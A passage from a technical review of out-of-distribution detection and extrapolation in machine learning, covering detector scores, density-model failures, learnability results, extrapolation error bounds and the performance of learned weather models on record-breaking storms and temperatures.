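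Other detectors use the logits z_k. The simplest takes the largest softmax probability and flags inputs for which it is low. The energy score is

E(x) = −ln Σ e^(z_k)

and high values count as suspicious. Unlike softmax, it depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of (5, 3) and (1, −1) both give a confidence of 88%, but their energies are −5.1 and −1.1. Energy can therefore register the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues found for many unfamiliar images. Neither score helps along a ray where one logit grows without limit, since confidence then rises and energy falls.

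### Density models

A generative model trained on the inputs alone can estimate their probability density p(x), but using low density to identify unfamiliar inputs can be badly misleading. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by training a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and testing it on images of house numbers. Glow assigned higher density to the house numbers, which averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, than to CIFAR-10 test images, which averaged 3.464 (a lower figure means a higher density).

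The difference adds up over the 3,072 values in each image to about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density around 10^994 times that of a typical familiar image. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher density to the house numbers. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to differences in the variance of the two datasets. In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, for example, the density at the centre is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times the density at a typical point, which lies about 10 from the centre. Yet the probability of drawing a point within 5 of the centre is less than one in a trillion. An unfamiliar dataset whose values vary less can lie in this central region, where the density is high but samples almost never fall.

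A detector could also flag densities that are too high, but p(x) alone can't establish whether x is more likely to come from some other distribution than from the training distribution. That also depends on the density of x under the other distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs are normal with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones are normal with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct density model ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model whose mean is wrongly set far below zero treats larger inputs as more unfamiliar and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to have the higher mean, and if their mean were −2, its AUROC would be 0.08.

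The same thing happened with real ImageNet features. As Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a Gaussian model's fit to them, the model got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

### Distance in high dimensions

Distances also become less informative as dimensions are added. Two points drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions are about √(2d) apart, with a standard deviation of about 1 for any d. The distance is 14 ± 1 in 100 dimensions and 141 ± 1 in 10,000, so a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away.

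Suppose unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in a single variable, whose mean is 3 standard deviations higher, and the detector uses distance from the centre. Its AUROC is 0.97 with one variable, about 0.85 with 10, about 0.67 with 100, and about 0.53 with 3,072. It falls because random variation in the other variables obscures the shift, which stays the same size. A detector that used only the shifted variable would stay at 0.97, but choosing that variable requires knowing how the unfamiliar inputs differ.

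### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more than technical, because feature-based and logit-based detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and logit-based detectors measure the network's uncertainty about the label. A classifier learns whatever separates its own classes, and nothing in its training requires it to learn what separates them from everything else.

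Their clearest example is a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because telling cats from aeroplanes or trucks doesn't require features that tell cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

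One study tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by using an oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. The test covered four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of unfamiliar images. Even the oracle made errors on the harder collections, and the study calls these errors irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear method might separate features that a linear one can't. The oracle is still a generous benchmark because it uses labels that no real detector has.

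Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features, as in the Gaussian example. Choosing the best number of principal components for each unfamiliar collection, using the unfamiliar images themselves, raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 components that worked best for detecting one collection, ImageNet-OOD, made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals.

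Logit-based detectors fail in a different way, because familiar images can be ambiguous and unfamiliar ones can look clear-cut. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label, so a good classifier's predictions for them should be uncertain. Detectors separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, produced the same uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

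Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Even with a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%. Combining feature and logit scores helped only in some cases.

Materials science provides similar evidence that doesn't depend on image classes. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of crystals. It held out groups such as nitrides or cubic crystals as unfamiliar, in 264 combinations of group, property and network. The best detector had a mean AUROC of 0.531. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged only 0.543, although they came close to 1 in a few combinations. So in most cases, the features contained little that even a supervised classifier could use.

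In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network predicted the unfamiliar materials at least as well as the familiar ones, so failing to detect them did little harm. But the detectors were also weak at finding bad predictions. Abstaining on the materials they rated most suspicious closed only 14% to 37% of the gap between abstaining at random and abstaining on the worst predictions first.

### Epistemic uncertainty and more data

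Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty for detection. It is supposed to rise away from the training data, but it also falls as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data from the training distribution, a model's parameters are known exactly and the epistemic term is zero, yet unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

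However, a fully Bayesian network can stay uncertain in the unused directions that Izmailov and colleagues studied, no matter how much data there is. The last-layer experiment has fewer such directions because it starts from features that already vary. But this remaining uncertainty isn't a reliable detector either, because it also responds to harmless noise.

Aldomà and colleagues respond differently to the failure of ensemble disagreement. They propose modelling the inputs and outcomes jointly, so that uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the domain is measured separately. This properly separates the two questions, but it requires estimating p(x), which has the problems that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

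### What can be learned from familiar data alone

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable for a class of problems if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error on every problem in the class as the amount of training data grows. No algorithm can do this if the class contains every possible problem.

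One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose that at some point the density of familiar inputs is twice that of unfamiliar inputs. If 10% of queries are unfamiliar, an input at that point is 18 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar, and the detector should accept it. If 90% are unfamiliar, the same input is 4.5 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, and the detector should reject it. The training data contain no information about what fraction of queries will be unfamiliar.

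Fang and colleagues proved that even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible images of CIFAR size, so the result gives little assurance for a realistic dataset. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the analysis to AUROC and again concludes that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

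Positive results require stronger assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance τ from the familiar support. Their procedure accepts only inputs that the data and this assumption guarantee are familiar. These are the inputs within τ of a training point, so the procedure is a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

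If the familiar support is convex and the distribution has a density, the same reasoning leads to the hull test. Detection can then be learned with enough data, but no fixed sample size is enough for every problem. For the nearest-neighbour version, a fixed sample size is enough if the support is bounded, but it can be enormous in high dimensions. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example, the nearest of a million training points was about 10 away from a typical new point, so any τ below that would reject most familiar inputs.

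### Far away but answerable

Even a perfect detector of distance would not show which questions the data can answer. Rocha and colleagues tested this with the target

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²)

which they call a radial chirp. They trained on 1,200 points in a quarter-ring between radius 1 and radius 2.2, and made queries at radii from 2.2 to 4.

The target depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π. The training points cover u from 1 to 4.84. A query at radius 3 has u = 9, which is equivalent to 9 − 2π ≈ 2.72, a value the training data include at a radius of about 1.65. Anyone who knows the period can therefore find the answer in the data. A query at radius 2.5 is closer to the data, but its value, u = 6.25, is not equivalent to any value in the training range. The data and the period together determine the target value for 56.3% of the queries.

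The determined (answerable) queries were on average further from the nearest training point than the rest, at 1.16 compared with 0.82. An ensemble of six networks also disagreed more about them, at 0.78 compared with 0.57. Distance and disagreement therefore both tended to rank the determined queries as less answerable than the others, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.67 in the wrong direction. A search over formulas recovered the target from the training data and was accurate on the determined queries to about 10^(−16).

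The result shows only that the detectors misjudged which answers could be determined. A warning about the ensemble's own predictions would have been right for both groups, because its errors were large on the determined queries (4.43) and on the others (4.21). The 56.3% also includes only answers that follow from the period. Anyone who trusts the full formula can compute every answer, and anyone who assumes neither the formula nor the period can't be sure of any. Unlike a query's distance from the data, whether it can be answered depends on the assumptions as well as the inputs.

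### When detectors work

Defenders of detection can fairly argue that few applications need a universal detector. A factory camera may only need to recognise a dirty lens, and a hospital may only need to catch scans of the wrong part of the body. The theory allows for such cases. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and popular benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

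If developers know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect, they can collect examples and train the classifier to recognize them as an extra class. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method works for a narrow shift that the examples represent well.

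In a CIFAR-10 experiment, training a network to be uncertain about a broad collection of outliers improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. That loss matters because users would often prefer a correct prediction to a warning when a photograph is blurred or a scan comes from a new machine.

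Distance from the training data is most useful when it is closely related to error, as in most of the datasets that Askanazi and Grinberg studied. Yu and colleagues found the same tendency in their benchmark. When the network did worse on unfamiliar materials than on familiar ones, distance and density detectors improved as the gap in error widened. But measuring that gap requires outcomes for unfamiliar materials, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a detector will work.

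A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 queries are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 40% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. It then flags 40 unfamiliar queries and 495 familiar ones, so about 93% of its warnings are false alarms. If it instead flagged 95% of unfamiliar inputs, which may be realistic for a narrow and well-understood shift, about 84% of its warnings would still be false.

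## Under what assumptions can extrapolation error be bounded?

A bound on extrapolation error depends on the assumption behind it. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) compares assumptions by the largest possible gap, at a distance δ outside the training support, between two functions that satisfy the assumption and agree everywhere on the support. This gap is zero for linear functions and 2Lδ for functions whose slope is at most L in absolute value. If we know only that the function is increasing, the gap is infinite, because the function can rise arbitrarily steeply after the last observation.

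### Limits on the slope

Under the Lipschitz assumption, the slope of the true function is at most L in size, so its value at x differs from a noise-free outcome at a training point by at most L times the distance from x to that point. The nearest training point usually gives the tightest limit. The sine has L = 1 and equals 0 at π, so its value at 3π/2 must be between −1.57 and 1.57. All three continuations from the start of the report fit within those limits.

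In high dimensions the limits are usually too wide to be useful. In the earlier example with 100 Gaussian variables, the nearest training point was about 10 away, which gives limits of ±10L. But by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a function of these inputs with slope at most L has a standard deviation of at most L. Always predicting the mean outcome, regardless of the neighbours, would therefore typically give an error of L or less.

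Many guarantees in machine learning concern average error instead of error at one input. Up to constants that depend on the slopes of the true function and the model, they have the form

error on test distribution ≤ error on training distribution + D

where D is a distance between the two distributions. It is often the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

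Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, use a growing cube to show how weak these guarantees are. If the training inputs are uniform on a d-dimensional cube of side 1 and the test inputs are uniform on one of side 1 + δ, the distance D grows like δ√d, and a common version of it equals δ√(d/3). With δ = 0.1, this version is 0.06 for one variable, 0.58 for 100 and 5.8 for 10,000, although each variable's range has grown by only 10%. More training data can shrink the first term but not D.

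The bound grows with d because the error itself can. Stretching 10,000 coordinates by 10% moves a typical point a long way, and a function that satisfies only the Lipschitz assumption may change in proportion to that distance, so a tighter bound requires a stronger assumption.

### Limits on higher derivatives

Pfister and Bühlmann assume that, in every direction, the q-th derivative of the true function is never more extreme outside the support than inside it, where the analyst chooses q. Their method bounds the function at x by extending it from a point on the support, using its value and first q − 1 derivatives there. It then adds Taylor's remainder term, with the q-th derivative set to its largest or smallest value on the support. Every starting point gives valid bounds, so the method keeps the tightest.

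The sine function satisfies the assumption at every order because each of its derivatives takes all values from −1 to 1 between −π and π. Its value at 3π/2 is −1, and the limits there are as follows.

| Order of derivative (q) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.57 | 1.57 |
| 2 | −2.80 | −0.34 |
| 3 | −2.22 | −0.92 |
| 4 | −1.18 | −0.67 |

At order 10, both limits are within 0.00003 of −1. Pfister and Bühlmann also prove that, on a closed and bounded input space, functions that satisfy the assumption come arbitrarily close to the limits, so narrower limits would require further assumptions.

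Whether the limits contain the true value can depend on the chosen order. For x² with data between −1 and 4, the first-order limits at x = 10 are 4 and 64, which exclude the true value of 100 because the slope keeps rising beyond the data. The second-order limits are both 100 because the second derivative is always 2.

High-order bounds also depend on derivatives that are hard to estimate from noisy measurements. The sine and its degree-9 polynomial are almost identical on the training interval, but the polynomial's tenth derivative is zero, so its tenth-order bounds at 3π/2 both equal −0.44, while the sine there is −1. If the nearest training point is 10 away, as in the Gaussian example, the remainder term contains the factor 10^q/q!, which stays above 1 until q reaches 25.

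### Assumptions about the tail

Extreme value theory relies on the distribution of the data more than on the shape of the function. The review by Engelke and colleagues starts from a classical result. For most well-known distributions, the values of X above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ determines how heavy the tail is. When the tail is heavy, multiplying a known quantile by a power of the ratio of probabilities gives a more extreme quantile.

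Suppose an insurer has 10,000 losses, 100 of them above 10 million, and estimates γ = 0.5 from those 100. The estimated loss exceeded in one case in a million is then about 10 million × (0.01/0.000001)^0.5 = 1,000 million. With 100 large losses, γ has a standard error of about 0.05, so a 95% confidence interval for this loss runs from about 400 million to 2,500 million. The interval accounts for the error in γ, but not for a change in the shape of the tail beyond the data.

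A similar idea works for inputs. Suppose that, far enough out, an input's direction becomes independent of its distance and both classes remain comparably common. According to Engelke and colleagues, Jalalzai and colleagues (2018) proved that under these conditions a classifier using only the direction can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on extreme inputs. An analyst can train this classifier on the most distant training inputs and apply it at any distance in the same direction.

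For regression, Buriticá and Engelke transform the input and the outcome so that each follows a Laplace distribution. For large inputs, the median outcome is then often close to linear in the input, so they extrapolate by extending the line. They can control the relative error only up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

All these methods rely mainly on the extreme cases, and their error depends on the number of those cases rather than the size of the whole sample. With 100 variables, the insurer's 100 large losses would amount to one per variable.

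### Noise in the input

Shen and Meinshausen use the noise to learn about the function beyond the range of the data. Whereas most regression models add noise to the outcome, as in Y = g(X) + η, they assume that it is added to the input, as in Y = g(X + η). An outcome recorded at the edge of the data may therefore be the value of g at a point beyond that edge.

For example, suppose g(x) = x², the recorded inputs run from 1 to 4, and the noise added to the input is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. At x = 3, 2.5% of outcomes exceed 15.8, which is also the median outcome at x = 3.98, so the noise must exceed 0.98 in 2.5% of cases. At x = 4, 2.5% of outcomes exceed 24.8, so g(4.98) = 24.8, although 4.98 is outside the recorded range.

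Shen and Meinshausen study models that add noise to the input before applying a function g. They prove that if g is smooth and strictly increasing or decreasing, and the noise can take arbitrarily large values in both directions, the distribution of outcomes on the support of the training inputs determines the distribution everywhere else. If the noise is added to the outcome instead, functions that meet the same assumptions and agree on the support can differ by any amount outside it. Their method, engression, fits the whole distribution of outcomes with a neural network.

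The theorem applies to a single input variable and assumes the distribution on the support is known exactly. With 1,000 outcomes at x = 4, the largest noise value would be about three standard deviations, so the data would reveal g only up to about 5.6.

In a test on air pollution data, engression learned to predict one pollutant from another using only the lowest quarter of the input values. It predicted well for some distance beyond the training range, then diverged moderately. Ordinary regression with the same networks gave predictions that varied wildly between runs.

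### Additive functions

Additive structure helps when each variable stays within its usual range but the combination is new. Dong and Ma (2022) proved that models of the form f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) can extrapolate to new combinations if each variable keeps roughly its training distribution and the variables weren't too strongly dependent on each other in training.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1 in the training data but are never both above 0.5. The point (0.9, 0.9) is off the support and outside the hull, but for an additive function

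f(0.9, 0.9) = f(0.9, 0.1) + f(0.1, 0.9) − f(0.1, 0.1)

and the training data cover all three points on the right. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) has a related result for a sum of two functions, each with its own group of inputs. If the first function comes from a simpler class, the error is less sensitive to changes in how the two groups occur together than to changes in the distribution of the second group.

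Assuming additivity doesn't help when a variable goes outside its training range, and it fails when effects interact. For f = x₁x₂, the additive formula gives 0.17 instead of 0.81. The training data would not show an interaction that begins only when both variables exceed 0.5, such as a reaction between two drugs that nobody has taken together at high doses.

### Smooth functions of many variables

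Adcock and colleagues have a positive result for holomorphic functions of many variables, even infinitely many. A holomorphic function has a derivative even when its inputs are complex numbers. Near any point it equals its Taylor series, so its values on a short interval determine its continuation. But small errors in the data can cause very large errors in the recovered continuation.

With one variable, suppose we fit a polynomial of degree n between −1 and 1 and use it out to ω. Define

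ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Extrapolating a fit of degree n can magnify the fitting error by a factor of up to about n·ζ(ω)^n, which is about 150,000 for n = 10 and ω = 1.5. A lower degree limits this factor, but the extrapolation error then shrinks only as a power of the number of measurements, m, while the error inside the interval shrinks exponentially.

With many variables, the error inside the training region already shrinks only as a power of m, so the error of stable extrapolation can shrink at the same kind of rate, and sometimes with the same exponent. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". That name overstates the benefit, because extrapolation is no easier than it was with one variable. The gap between the two rates is smaller only because convergence inside the training region is slower.

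The result depends on later variables mattering less and less. Each variable i has a weight b_i, and a smaller weight means that the function is smoother in that variable. A budget ε limits how far the function must extend smoothly in all variables together. The training inputs are uniform on a box where every variable lies between −1 and 1. The test inputs can have any distribution on a larger box, where variable i lies between −ω_i and ω_i. For some p between 0 and 1, the condition is

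Σ b_i(r_i − 1) < ε, where r_i = ζ(ω_i)^(2/p − 1)

The products b_i·r_i must also decrease fast enough that the sum of their p-th powers is finite, even when each product is replaced by the largest product from that position onward. A variable can therefore go far beyond its training range only if the function is very smooth in that variable, and the finite sum limits all the variables jointly.

If the condition holds, then with high probability the largest error anywhere on the larger box is at most a constant times

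(m / log⁴m)^(1 − 1/p) + ‖e‖ / log²m

where ‖e‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurement errors. With p = 1/2, the first term shrinks like 1/m, apart from the logarithms. A smaller p gives a faster rate but makes the condition harder to meet.

One of their test functions is a product of terms proportional to 1/(x_i + 1 + 2i²), with 32 variables. Their formulas give a guaranteed rate close to 1/m inside the training box and on boxes up to about 3.6% wider in every variable. The rate falls to about m^(−0.41) for a box 10% wider, and there is no guarantee beyond 34%. A box 10% wider in all 32 variables has 21 times the volume, so about 95% of points spread uniformly over it lie outside the training box. The condition may be stricter than necessary, because in the experiments a practical polynomial method tested on a box 80% wider still improved with more data.

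The ranges can even grow without limit as i increases. Suppose b_i is a small multiple of i^(−4) and ω_i = √i, so that the hundredth variable can reach ten times its training range. The error still falls almost as fast as m^(−1.25), compared with m^(−3) inside the training box. This is possible because the function is extremely smooth in the variables that go furthest beyond their training ranges.

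Measurement noise weakens the guarantee. If every measurement has an error of size χ, then ‖e‖ grows in proportion to √m, and beyond some point more data stops improving the bound. With p = 1/2, the best guaranteed accuracy is proportional to χ^(2/3), or about 10^(−4) for measurement errors of 10^(−6). The constant in the bound is also unknown in practice, so the theorem gives a rate of improvement but not an error bar.

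### Wings and fluids

Adcock and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. One learned a ten-input engineering formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. For nine of the inputs, the formula stays smooth up to a limit that varies by input, from 2.1 to 9 times the training range. The tenth input has no limit. The test boxes extended a fixed fraction of the way to these limits, with the tenth capped at 10. The error fell as a power of m on every test box, though more slowly on larger boxes, and was far below the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions.

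The slowdown can greatly increase the amount of data needed. For a formula describing an electrical circuit, the error fell as m^(−0.4) inside the training box and as m^(−0.19) on a box 30% wider, where m is the number of training samples. Halving the error therefore takes about six times as much data inside the training box and about 38 times as much on the wider box.

The other main experiment used the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The network had to predict how a swirling fluid evolves from its initial state. It was trained on smooth initial states and tested on rougher ones. Again the error fell as a power of m at every level of roughness, but more slowly for the roughest states.

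The proof uses networks specially built to imitate polynomials, unlike the ordinary networks tested in the experiments. Fitting the polynomials directly would mean solving a separate least-squares problem for each of a large collection of candidate sets of terms. The proof also requires the test box to be known in advance, whereas the tested networks were trained without that information. The experiments therefore support the general idea more than the theorem, and nobody has explained why ordinary networks do so well on these problems.

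### A bound that gives a number

Wei and colleagues, who extrapolated across phase transitions, derived a bound on extrapolation error that a user can compute without outcomes from the new region. They assume that the model's error, as a function of the inputs, belongs to a chosen class, such as polynomials up to some degree. They then find the largest possible ratio, for any function in that class, of its mean squared value on the new region to its mean squared value on the training region. The bound is the validation error multiplied by this ratio.

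If the training region is the interval from −1 to 1 and the new region runs from 1 to 2, the ratio is about 8 for straight lines and 61 for quadratics. It is infinite for the class of all functions, because a function can be zero on the training region and nonzero on the new one.

In all five physical systems that Wei and colleagues studied, the bound stayed at a nearly constant multiple of the actual ratio. The Gaussian process's error bars had roughly the right shape but were too small. The polynomial assumption held exactly only for the magnet, so the bound's success on the other systems is an empirical finding.

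### Finding the exact rule

Rocha and colleagues make the most demanding claim, arguing that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The model must be able to express the true rule, and the data must identify it. A ReLU network can extrapolate |x| exactly after training on an interval around zero, because it extends linearly beyond that interval. It can also express a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that cover only three teeth don't determine where the other 47 are.

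Networks with a built-in symmetry fit this account. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble to predict 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. The ensemble computed r exactly, then applied a learned network to it. Its error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at new angles, where only the built-in part had to extrapolate. At new radii, its error was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for an ordinary ensemble.

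Symbolic regression, which recovered the radial chirp, searches for a formula without being given part of it. When the researchers removed the sine from the list of allowed operations, the search returned a wrong formula, but its error on the training data was about 10,000 times the noise level, so they could detect the failure. The search takes a lot of computation, and in benchmark comparisons such methods still fail to recover a substantial share of known equations.

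People can also build the nonlinear part of a rule into a network's inputs. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of objects under gravity, and the networks extrapolated badly to new masses and distances. The networks did better when the inputs included the direction of the pull and the mass divided by the squared distance, because they then had to learn only a linear function.

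If "generalises" means making small errors, the results of Adcock and colleagues contradict the claim. No polynomial equals 1/(x + 3), but suitable polynomials fitted between −1 and 1 have errors out to x = 2 that shrink roughly like 0.64^n as the degree n grows. At x = 4 the same polynomials diverge. The function is smooth there, but its singularity at x = −3 limits how far the polynomials converge in both directions.

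Given enough accurate data, approximation can make the error as small as we like on a suitable fixed region, while the exact formula works at any distance. Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion isn't about accuracy. On that reading, it is hard to dispute, but it is also close to a definition, since only the true function is correct everywhere.

A fitted rule can extrapolate well even if it is slightly wrong. Aguilar and colleagues used planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. A linear fit to the logarithms gave exponents of 1.493 for orbital distance and −0.493 for the star's mass, where Kepler's third law has 1.5 and −0.5. Its error on the distant planets was 3.8%, compared with 79% for a neural network trained on the raw values and 61% for one trained on logarithms. The error of 0.007 in the first exponent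 adds only about 1.6% to the prediction error for every tenfold increase in distance.

### Can data confirm the assumption?

Data can rule out many of these assumptions. If two outcomes differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs, the slope limit L is too low. Clear curvature rules out a straight line. But even noise-free data covering the whole support couldn't refute Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption, because that assumption compares the function outside the support with the function inside.

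Confirming an assumption is harder, because different functions can be nearly identical wherever there are data. Aguilar and colleagues suggest holding out data from a strip just beyond the training range and choosing the assumption that best predicts them. If two candidate functions differ by ε inside the training range and diverge at a rate r beyond it, a strip of width √3·ε/r is enough for the gap between them to be at least as large in the strip as in the training range.

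They tested this on data from a sine function, with four candidate models. Validation on the held-out strip selected the periodic model in all 300 trials, while ordinary cross-validation selected it in 81.3% and a polynomial in the rest. This is useful evidence, but only as far as the strip extends, because a curve that repeats throughout the strip may still stop repeating beyond it.

A model based on a wrong assumption can also fit the training data better than one based on the correct assumption. In a test with periodic functions of several variables, a model with a frequency 10% too low had an error of 0.004 inside the training range, half that of the model with the correct frequency. Outside the range, its error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the correct model. When four variables interacted, a model given the correct periodic form for only some of them had errors between 0.503 and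 0.599, worse than the 0.353 it had without any periodic assumption.

Even with the correct form for every variable, the model in this test needed about 4^d training points for d variables. That is about a million points for 10 variables and 10^60 for 100.

The best support for an assumption therefore often comes from outside the dataset. Wei and colleagues could justify a low-degree polynomial for the magnet from the established theory of phase transitions, but they acknowledge having no such justification in advance for most of their other systems. Astronomers have better grounds for extending Kepler's law to distant exoplanets, because it follows from a theory of gravity tested on planets, moons and spacecraft in our solar system.

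## How do weather models handle events beyond their training record?

Weather forecasting tests extrapolation on a large scale, because forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened. Physics-based models offer an alternative to learning everything from data, because they solve equations for the motion and heating of the air. They approximate small-scale processes such as clouds, but the equations should still hold in a storm stronger than any on record.

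Learned models are trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Most use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which covers the globe with about a million grid points. One learned model, FourCastNet, represents each state of the atmosphere with 20 variables at each point, or about 20 million numbers. Its training data, from 1979 to 2015, contain about 54,000 states, six hours apart. Training adjusts the network until it predicts each state from the one before with a small average error. To forecast further ahead, users feed each prediction back in as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps.

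### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet could predict the strongest tropical cyclones after training only on weaker ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They measured strength by air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms, and removed every training state with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This excluded roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale.

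Removing the strong storms cut the training data by a quarter, so the researchers also trained a control version on a set of the same size that kept those storms and omitted other states at random. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5.

Each version of the model was used to make 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023, with five networks each run from 51 slightly different starting states. When the training data included strong storms, the predicted pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all the forecasts, though about a day late. When it didn't, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening, with pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. The actual minimum in ERA5 was about 960 hPa, according to a later summary by Sun and colleagues.

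The other storms followed the same pattern. None of the forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms reached the observed minimum pressure. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data. This is more like the drift towards familiar outputs that Kang and colleagues found than the straight-line growth of a ReLU network.

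Ordinary tests would have missed the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

These networks' training data also included pressures below 988 hPa, since storms outside the tropics often reach them. But lower pressure is much more closely tied to stronger wind in the tropics than at higher latitudes. The training data contained the individual values but not the kind of storm that combines them.

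Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean helped. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the Western Pacific, or only the North Atlantic, the networks predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in that ocean, and many forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. The forecasts were usually still worse than those from networks trained on all the data, but they were about as good for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. The experiment covers a single model, chosen partly because it took little compute to train, but its controls make it the clearest evidence that a learned weather model can fail to extrapolate to storms stronger than those in its training data.

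### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied real record-breaking events instead of artificial gaps. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Over land, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

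One study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was better at nearly all lead times. The learned models' forecasts were generally too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and the models predicted too few records.

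The machine learning models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, while the error of HRES grew much less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the machine learning models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme training value. A forecast stuck exactly at the old record would be wrong by 1°C if the event exceeded the record by 1°C, and by 5°C if it exceeded it by 5°C.

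However, a model can produce the same pattern without failing to extrapolate. The three learned models give a single forecast and train on squared error or similar measures, which reward predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 25% chance of 42°C and a 75% chance of 38°C, the best forecast by squared error is 39°C, which is 3°C too low whenever the 42°C occurs. Even an ideal forecast of the average will therefore look too moderate if it is judged only on days that turned out extreme. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), a study of US heat waves, supports this explanation. It found that GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts were too cool during summer heat waves in their training years as well as in later ones.

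Averaging probably doesn't fully explain the gap between HRES and the learned models. It should matter least at short lead times, when there is little uncertainty to average over, but the gap was widest at those lead times. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, instead of cases where a record occurred, and HRES still did better.

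### Forecasting probabilities instead of averages

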